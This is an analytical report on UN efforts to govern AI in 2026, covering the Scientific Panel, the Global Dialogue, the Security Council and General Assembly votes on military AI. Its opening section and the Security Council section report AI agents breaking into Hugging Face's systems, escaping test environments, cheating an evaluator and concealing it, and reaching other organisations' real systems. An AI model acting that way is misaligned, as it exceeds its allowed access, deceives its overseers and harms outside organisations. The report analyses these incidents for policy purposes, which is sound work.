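The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, two days before Bengio addressed the Security Council. The brief is about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and covers events between May and July, while OpenAI was training and evaluating the agents on cybersecurity. The agents also escaped from their test environments, communicated with one another, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

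The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. It treats the incident as a warning of one way this could happen, and finds that halting these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

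The panel concludes from this incident that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more worryingly, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they are doing. Engineers know how to fix poor security, but if the panel is right about training, better security may only help temporarily, because a more capable agent could plan around it. One incident can't show how common the problem is, and the panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

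The panel kept closer to its remit here than it had in July. It set out options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, without recommending any. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good reason for governments to pool reports, even if they reject UN rules.

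### Why governments do not approve the text

Governments can dismiss the panel's findings more easily than those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because they did not help word them. The IPCC's member governments help to define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. They can soften the text, but approving it also commits them to it. In 2021, 195 governments approved a summary that described human warming of the planet as "unequivocal", and any of them that disputed this now would contradict its own delegates.

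In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for the bloc of developing countries, explains how the AI panel came to differ from the IPCC. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest way to guide the panel's administration and more say over who joined it, but richer countries strongly opposed any government influence. Oweke adds that the IPCC's assessments take six to seven years, partly because so many people review them.

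Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and by consensus. Under that rule, the AI panel's first report would probably not have been published, because the United States, which voted against the panel's membership, could have delayed the text indefinitely.

The International AI Safety Report is a closer parallel. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where 30 countries, the EU and the UN backed the idea, and it took inspiration from the IPCC, according to Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first edition brought together 75 experts who had full discretion over the content, according to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* by Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024). The British government supplied the secretariat.

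| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |
| Governments' part in choosing experts | They nominate authors | They nominated an advisory panel | They may nominate candidates, and the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary | The experts | The members, by "broad consensus" |
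| Frequency | Every six to seven years | Yearly | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The panel's evidence partly overlaps with the Safety Report's. Bengio leads both, and the panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A government that reads the same warning in both should not treat it as two independent findings. The panel's main advantage is its membership. The Assembly appointed all its members, and a minister in Senegal or Pakistan can point to a compatriot among them.

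### Company ties and missing rules

Negotiators widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke counts four members who work mainly for such companies in the United States. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ties to a company's funder are generally weaker than employment by the company, but either could make a member reluctant to criticise the company.

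In July, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticized the panel for naming its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without disclosing how much they gave. The panel had also not explained how it manages members' interests or decides what to write when members disagree.

The panel replies that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Members have also promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source, and the UN University staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These are useful protections against orders, but they do less about other influences, such as an employee's loyalty to an employer. Publishing every member's declared interests would help more. The Assembly required candidates to disclose their interests, but did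 not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It did ask for voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of donors without amounts arguably falls short of that.

The panel also began work without agreed procedures. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for it and settled for a vague resolution. At the vote in February, Britain urged the members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. On these questions, the preliminary report contains only a short statement that it reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which findings the members disputed.

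Governments also wanted to limit the role of UN offices. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on a range of UN bodies. In practice, the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle its fundraising and communications. Other UN bodies supply most of the rapporteurs. Gill's office has a larger role than governments intended, though this doesn't show that it influences the findings.

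### Who is responsible for what an AI system does

The panel's preliminary report describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this definition leaves out the people who make the systems. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped that phrase in 2023, though the EU's AI law still describes systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the omission in their policies, but he concedes that the panel elsewhere traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

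The definition probably matters less than he thinks. EU lawmakers placed heavy duties on the companies that provide AI systems by defining "provider" separately, and a government that adopted the panel's wording could do the same.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a more serious complaint about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel. The three argue that OpenAI's agents behaved as the company had built them to, taking harmful shortcuts because it had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the limits weak. In their view, the panel shifts the blame from a company to its software and neglects legal liability by calling this misalignment. They also object to passages that give the agents motives, such as the claim that agents "willingly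 took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit their group.

The panel had anticipated some of this. In the brief, it explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and it attributes that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. It also discusses civil liability, but notes that courts would face hard questions about causation and reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover.

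OpenAI's agents could have been misaligned even if the company was at fault. OpenAI presumably did not want them to attack Hugging Face, and researchers use "misalignment" to mean roughly that a system pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend. A court would also need a technical account of what the agents did to decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. But Tucker and colleagues are right about the language. A disclaimer does little good if the panel later ignores it, and describing agents as making a "sacrifice" gives sceptical governments an easy excuse to dismiss the rest.

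### Speed and sources

The panel had only three months to assess a whole field, and its report shows signs of haste. In the summary, the panel writes that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent, uses 1940 as the baseline and limits the claim to the United States.

Some of the evidence also comes from interested parties. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, criticises the panel for relying on Anthropic and a partner for its account of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. The reference list largely confirms this, since the panel cites Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which had used the model on its Firefox browser. The panel had few alternatives because Anthropic had restricted access to selected organisations,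 but it should have told readers more plainly that a company was describing its own product.

A slower report would have had a different weakness, because figures on AI go out of date quickly. The panel reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In November Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for a new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That model could use tools, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but the panel's figure was clearly out of date within five months. Its next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

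Thematic briefs are a better way to keep up. The panel published its account of the Hugging Face incident about two months after it happened, although it labelled the text an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel had unusually good material for this brief because both companies had disclosed what happened and METR had investigated. A developer could choose to disclose much less after the next incident.

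## Whether the Global Dialogue can lead to common rules

The Global Dialogue has met once, for two days in July 2026. It has no power to make rules, but it could lead to them indirectly. The co-chairs of its second session, in May 2027, must try to get governments to agree on priorities for AI governance before the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact.

### Two days a year and no negotiated text

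Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Dialogue meets every year for up to two days alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they choose the main topics. Ministers give speeches, the Scientific Panel presents its yearly report, and companies, researchers and campaigners discuss particular themes with governments.

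After the Dialogue, the co-chairs write a summary, which governments neither negotiate nor approve. According to the UN's *FAQ*, this was a deliberate choice that lets every country take part "on equal footing", without the constraints of a formal negotiation. Negotiating a text on AI governance in two days would also be impractical, since governments needed from January to August 2025 to agree on the four-page resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue.

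Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that a summary carries less political weight when governments haven't negotiated it. Nobody can hold a government to it, and diplomats can't cite it in later talks as wording that every government has accepted. Supplying such wording is one of the few clear effects that UN texts on AI have had.

No government can block the co-chairs' summary, so the co-chairs can report ideas that some delegations dislike. Outsiders can also try to influence the summary. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* sets out what campaigners thought the co-chairs should include. In a negotiation, the campaigners would have needed a government to propose their wording.

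### What 1,532 submissions showed

The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Tammsaar said in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that they spent 248 days preparing. From January 2026 they held thematic, regional and online consultations. Anyone could also send in written views until 30 April, and the UN received 1,532 submissions.

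Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). These rankings do not necessarily show that the groups disagree about whether AI is dangerous. In a questionnaire that the OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, the organisers asked which of the Dialogue's seven themes were priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". They allowed up to four answers, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. The wording also encouraged respondents to name work they could do themselves, which for Malawi's government could include training officials but not testing frontier developers, since the country has none.

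The ranking is therefore weak evidence that governments dismiss the risks, but better evidence of how they will want to spend their time. Even if all 193 member states had each replied once, they would have sent only about one in eight of the submissions. But the consultations on common priorities will be between governments, and the groups that put safety first can only contribute ideas.

The ITU also described a consensus that the process should continue, because more than 500 submissions asked for this, though they made up only about a third of the total. The other respondents may not have objected, but people who write to a new forum are probably more likely than most to want it to continue.

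### Who came to Geneva

More than 3,000 people took part on 6 and 7 July, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN also counts six heads of state and government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher numbers, with over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Tammsaar had already spoken of nearly 4,000 at the opening ceremony, so the higher numbers may be registrations. By the co-chairs' count, about 30 UN members sent nobody, even though the meeting's main attraction is that every country has a seat.

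At the opening, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, a request he repeated in November. Tammsaar hoped for a "San Francisco moment", referring to the city where governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945. But in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, he described a more modest objective for the two days, "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them".

The co-chairs had grouped the seven themes from the resolution into four clusters:

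- AI's opportunities and its effects on society, the economy and culture
- AI divides, including capacity-building and open-source models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how well different countries' rules fit together
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Open models appeal to many developing countries, while some safety researchers worry that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. The co-chairs grouped open models with capacity-building, which probably made delegates more likely to discuss the benefits.

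A government and an outside participant co-chaired each cluster. After an opening discussion, they heard remarks from people who had signed up in advance, according to a UN programme note. The first two clusters met at the same time, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A country with a single delegate therefore had to choose between the session on AI's effects on society and the one on capacity-building, which governments had ranked first. The Group of 77 had asked the organisers to avoid this.

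Time was also short for ministers, who had two hours on the first day and ninety minutes on the second for their statements. If all 163 delegations had spoken in those two segments, each would have had less than 80 seconds.

The United States sent a speaker, Katy Strickland, even though it had voted in February against appointing the Scientific Panel's members. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, she said that companies often understand AI's development better than governments do, and that countries should involve industry in shaping standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also spoke. Because there was nothing to sign, American officials could easily attend without accepting any UN role in governing AI.

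The organisers wanted something more practical than speeches, so they set up an online Partnerships Hub, which displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. But López told reporters that the hub contained initiatives "that are already happening", so the total doesn't show how many resulted from the Dialogue.

### What the co-chairs found in common

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It contains four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. In brief, they are:

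- AI can do much for development, provided that societies weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
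- Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and others, for which the UN is a "distinctive convening platform".

Few delegates would have objected to any of this. The last point is especially cautious, since even a government that wants the UN to make no rules could accept a "convening platform". The Group of 77 goes further and wants the UN to be the main forum.

None of the four areas covers testing of frontier systems, incident reporting or loss of control, although one cluster was about safety and most groups outside government had ranked it first. The areas seem to follow the clusters, but the one that matches the safety cluster has become a general statement about cooperation and "interoperable approaches".

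Some participants offered more specific ideas. One speaker asked for "minimum practical compatibility" in areas including risk classification, testing and incident reporting, which each country would phase in as its institutions allowed, according to a UN transcript. In the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a panellist who works with AI companies said evaluation should be standard everywhere, while rules for using AI should depend on the country and the industry.

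There may be some agreement among the countries that matter most. At an expert meeting on a possible global compact on extreme AI risks, hosted by the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, researchers presented a study comparing the policies of the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the study found convergence on how to measure frontier models and on evaluating them before release. The finding commits none of the eight, and getting 163 delegations to acknowledge the overlap would be harder than identifying it. But the study suggests that common tests are a realistic subject for the next session.

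The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Child protection may be the easiest place to start. Tammsaar told reporters that governments can put aside their political differences on the subject. Guterres used the opening to propose a pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, under independent oversight, before releasing it. They would also prevent their systems from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress with human help. The testing promise matters well beyond child safety, because a government that accepts independently overseen testing before release for a homework chatbot will find it harder to call the same requirement unreasonable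 for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Plans for May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Assembly's president appointed them on 16 October, which gives them 199 days to prepare, about seven weeks less than their predecessors had. Their job is also harder, because they must hold the consultations on "common understandings". The resolution doesn't require them to finish by May, so they could continue into the summer, provided the result is ready for the Compact's review.

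The formal channel that Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay have proposed would bring the Panel's evidence into these talks before May. The best argument for it is timing. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva session. If the next report is as late, governments will have done much of their consulting without it. The Center on International Cooperation similarly proposes that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations and the design of the session. The Panel's thematic briefs could help, since the Panel can publish them without waiting for the annual report.

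Bogantes Zamora and Finlay's common safety baseline would draw on engineering standards as well as diplomatic texts. They would ground it in international human rights law, which may cause disagreement. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, writing in EJIL: Talk!, found that the EU and Australia called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries that promotes capacity-building didn't mention human rights. The speeches were short, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean opposition. All of these governments let the 2024 American resolution pass, which called for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The new co-chairs could start from that wording.

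Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a trust fund for poorer participants, similar to the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The need is clear, since just four donors answered the UN's call to support participants from developing countries in July: Slovakia's foreign ministry, the ASEAN Foundation and two German political foundations, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Heinrich Böll. A fund would make attendance more predictable, but governments would still have to pay into it, and only one of those four donors is a government.

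### A conversation or a series of speeches

Six months before the Geneva meeting, Camelli and de Mooij warned against "two days of scripted national statements". Ayalew and colleagues made the same point afterwards, writing that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". They found that participants often called for some coordination of rules but made few suggestions about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

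The format encouraged speeches. Ministers read statements one after another, and registered speakers took up much of the time in the clusters. A minister with a prepared text and a few minutes has little chance to answer the previous speaker. Governments would probably reveal more about where they disagree in sessions where a few of them question the Panel or compare how each would handle the same AI incident.

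Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, also told reporters that when India objected to the chatbot Grok being able to undress women and girls in photographs, the feature was disabled within a very short time. She encouraged others to do the same. Her example does little to support the case for a global forum, because India, which has a large market, achieved this without waiting for 193 states to agree.

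Most countries, however, don't have a market the size of India's. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Digital Futures Lab researchers Aneja and Gupta call the Dialogue a "rare opportunity" at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. Officials from a small country can use it to hear how regulators elsewhere handle the same companies and to look for allies. Talking can also correct false impressions. Statements by some members of the Group of 77 suggest that the group would accept limits on frontier AI in return for access to the technology, and the rich countries that want those limits need somewhere to find out whether it would.

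Shared understanding of this kind is valuable, but it falls far short of common rules. The consultations are a better test of whether the Dialogue can lead to them. Governments will have made progress if their "common understandings" include a commitment specific enough that others could see when one of them broke it, such as using the same form to report serious AI incidents. They should be able to agree on that, because each government would keep control of its own decisions. A limit on what companies may release would be much harder to agree on, because it would need the consent of the United States and China.

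The Dialogue may not have long to produce results. The UN calls its goal "cumulative", and the resolution provides for yearly meetings, but the Assembly has scheduled only the one in May and may decide at the Compact's review whether to continue. If Williams and Cha aim for something specific, a few governments may refuse to agree, but settling for another list of points that nobody disputes will help anyone who wants to argue at the review that the Dialogue isn't worth keeping.

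## The Security Council and military AI

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Military AI, and any AI accident serious enough to threaten peace, is a matter for the Security Council and the General Assembly's First Committee. The Council could do much more about a dangerous system than either of the new bodies, because every member state must carry out the sanctions it orders. It has held five formal meetings on AI or closely related subjects since July 2023, but none appears to have produced a binding decision.

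### The first three meetings

Council members take turns as president each month, and the president can choose a subject for a high-profile meeting. The United Kingdom used its turn in July 2023 to hold the first formal meeting on AI, and the United States held the second in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also mentions an informal meeting on AI and hate speech, which Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023. The Council can't take decisions at such informal meetings.

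The first two formal meetings were general introductions. In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told ambassadors that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone. In December 2024 Antony Blinken chaired a discussion of opportunities and risks, as Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* records. The speakers included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University.

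South Korea made a debate on AI the main event of its Council presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea asked governments to compare their approaches to military AI and to consider what the Council might do, a more pointed question than those raised at earlier meetings. Guterres responded mainly by asking states to review military AI systems for legality, keep humans accountable for them and agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that operate without human control.

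Yoshua Bengio also spoke at that debate, a few months before he joined the Scientific Panel. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, he said that scientists did not know how to make AI systems reliably follow instructions. He warned that countries that distrust each other would need technical means of verifying any agreement on AI, as they had for nuclear weapons. He also asked governments to plan for a loss of control over AI, even if the probability was small.

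### The meeting of 23 September 2026

A year later Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". France had convened the meeting, the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and by then he had real incidents to describe, involving AI from two companies. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days of the July break-in. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software code. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes all of these incidents.

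Bengio said the agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry. He said they had claimed they would slow down if they could, and that they were able to.

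That is true of the companies together, but less so of any one of them, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Governments could solve this by applying the same limit to every developer. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require companies to get official permission for their most capable systems. National governments could do this without the UN, although one country's licensing rules would not stop a competitor in another.

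Sam Altman accepted that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that he wanted governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape those decisions. He also reminded the Council that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before. Dario Amodei proposed more specific tasks for the Council, including agreeing not to let AI build biological weapons. Both men asked governments to prevent any one company or country from holding too much of AI's power. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke by video link. The Council had invited both him and Altman, whose companies were on opposite sides of the July break-in.

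In their replies, the members mostly repeated positions they had taken elsewhere. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Britain's Ed Miliband as saying of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right". France again called for international rules, the United States objected to global governance, Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and China defended each country's freedom to choose its technology. Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo worried about who would be left out. Three of the five permanent members would therefore have to change their positions, or at least make an exception, before the Council could impose international controls on frontier developers.

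Meanwhile, Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the American and Chinese governments were discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. They reached their narrow agreement that month without the Council. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is "not in the driver's seat" on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

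The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres used his speech to propose his common baselines for frontier systems, but much of it was about war. Xinhua reported that he named three dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods that make it harder for warring parties to agree on facts, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

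### When AI could count as a threat to peace

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether a situation is a "threat to the peace", or whether a state has already broken the peace or committed aggression. That decision allows the Council to use its strongest powers, which are sanctions under Article 41 and force under Article 42. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly.

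The Security Council can declare a threat to international peace and security even when no hostile actor is behind it, as it did in September 2014 with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. On the same reasoning, it could declare an AI system that had escaped human control a threat to peace even if no person had directed it. In the Ebola resolution, however, the Council mostly asked governments for aid and cooperation, and ordering restrictions on a company or a technology would be a much bigger step.

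In principle, the Council could also act against a developer, as it has against companies that helped North Korea's weapons programmes, whose assets it required states to freeze. But it has no inspectors or police who can enter a data centre and switch off its computers, so it would have to order states to freeze the developer's money, stop supplying it with chips or block its services. The cooperation of the state that hosts the data centre would matter most, because without it other states could do only limited damage from outside.

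The incidents so far would make weak cases for Security Council action. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but Hugging Face and OpenAI are both headquartered in the United States, and the incident caused no dispute between governments. The Australian case crossed a border, but access to a government's health statistics is far less serious than an epidemic or a war. A case would be much stronger if an agent had disabled power grids or hospitals in several countries and its developer could not stop it, or if the host government had known of the danger and done nothing.

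The Council could act more easily against misuse by terrorists. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, in which it called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and ordered every state to pass laws to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution addressed a general danger and named no offending country. The Council could adopt a similar resolution requiring every state to prevent AI developers on its territory from helping such groups with biological weapons. This would meet at least part of Amodei's request, and the United States and China would both benefit if other countries took more care.

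An AI resolution modelled on resolution 1540 would also revive the complaint that fifteen states should not make laws for everyone else. Pakistan raised that objection in 2004 as an elected member of the Council, although it voted for resolution 1540. It is on the Council again, and its foreign minister has warned that pacing AI must not become gatekeeping. Developing countries would find such a resolution more acceptable if it came with help for governments that have no experts to check an AI model. Resolution 1540 invited states to offer similar help.

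### How the veto protects host states

The veto applies to declarations under Article 39, so the United States and China could each block one aimed at its own developers. Britain and France also have sizeable AI industries, including Google DeepMind, based in London, and Mistral, based in Paris. Permanent members usually obstruct the Council to protect their allies, but with AI they would be protecting their own companies.

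Article 27 of the Charter makes one limited exception to the veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. If Australia took a dispute with the United States over OpenAI's agents to the Council, it could argue that the United States had to abstain. But the exception covers only recommendations for a settlement, so the United States could still veto sanctions. Members have also seldom followed the rule in recent decades.

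A permanent member rarely has to cast its veto, because other governments usually don't put forward a text they know will fail. So the absence of vetoes on AI is not a sign of agreement. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, which gives a permanent member some reason to avoid one. The prospect of a debate probably does little to deter the present American administration, which is open about its opposition.

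The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points to another problem, which is that AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. But the Council can act quickly when its permanent members want the same thing. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, in a resolution all five permanent members wanted. It could probably move just as fast after an AI disaster that frightened Washington and Beijing equally. It is much less useful for preventing such a disaster, because the states that host AI companies would have to accept limits on them before suffering the harm.

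### Five gaps in the Council's work

Even without the veto, the Council would be badly prepared. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper subtitled "Aware but Unwired", describes five practical gaps:

- The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- Its work on particular countries doesn't consistently cover AI.
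- Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
- The Council has not worked out what AI means for deciding that something threatens peace under Article 39.
- It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

The first gap is the easiest to narrow. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November. The group could give members regular advice between the large meetings, which have so far depended heavily on which country was president. The Scientific Panel could advise the Council on civilian systems that escape control, but the Council needs another source of advice on military AI.

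The second and third gaps matter most in actual wars. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that a Russian drone had chosen its target by itself in August and killed three Ukrainians. The reporters wrote that the drone was "seemingly" using AI. Outsiders may find it very hard to tell whether a soldier or a program chose a target, because the evidence may be in software that only the attacker holds. The Council could ask for its regular reports on wars to cover AI, but Russia would have strong reasons to resist this in reports on Ukraine.

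The fourth gap is partly a legal question and partly a choice. The Council was designed to deal with identifiable culprits, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation argues, but AI can hide who is responsible. Responsibility matters more for sanctions than for Article 39, however, and the Council didn't need a culprit to call Ebola a threat. Members could discuss now what sort of AI incident would qualify as a threat, while no particular company is under suspicion. Even an informal understanding might save time in an emergency, but a state that hosts AI companies may prefer vagueness because a clear test could later apply to one of them.

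The NYU paper realistically treats agreement among the permanent members on a new subsidiary body for AI as unlikely, so it recommends adapting existing tools through regular briefings and better use of expert monitors. It predicts that the permanent members developing military AI will resist limits on it, and suggests that the Council start with AI's use in conflict prevention and peace operations, which the Council had already discussed informally on 2 September 2026. This is sensible advice for making the Council better informed, but it would do little to restrain a frontier developer, and closing all five gaps would not change the veto.

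The debates themselves may also be valuable because they can shape customary international law. This consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind states without a treaty. If governments keep endorsing an idea such as "meaningful human control", they may gradually help to turn it into such a rule. The General Assembly's votes on military AI are a good way to see how far this has gone.

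### The General Assembly on military AI

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has moved faster than the Council on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea led work on a draft resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly's First Committee approved in November 2024 and the full Assembly adopted in December as resolution 79/239.

Military AI covers much more than autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also includes software that sorts intelligence, recommends targets or suggests a course of action to a commander, even if a person makes the final decision. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, governments were concerned about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of military AI to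 armed groups. They encouraged one another to address these dangers at every level but did not prohibit anything.

Guterres published his first report on the subject in June 2025 and recommended a dedicated process open to all states. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, but arranged only three days of informal talks in Geneva. On the same day it adopted its first text on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons.

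| Text | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

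The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Support for the general text hardly changed in a year, but the United States moved from voting for it to voting against it. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats feared the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control of the technology. That is a large objection to three days of informal talks, and it makes more sense as an attempt to stop the process before other governments come to expect more from it.

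Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained on the same text. China, Britain and France, three of the Council's five permanent members, neither opposed it nor abstained. They were thus willing to let the Assembly discuss military AI, although they have very little to lose from discussion.

### Humans and nuclear weapons

The nuclear text was more controversial because it was more specific. In its first paragraph, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. "Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly can use in a recommendation.

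An early-warning system might mistake harmless signals for missiles, or an enemy might feed it false data, and leaders could have only minutes to decide whether to fire. Klare reports that experts, including former military officials, worry that corrupted data could lead to a hasty or misguided launch.

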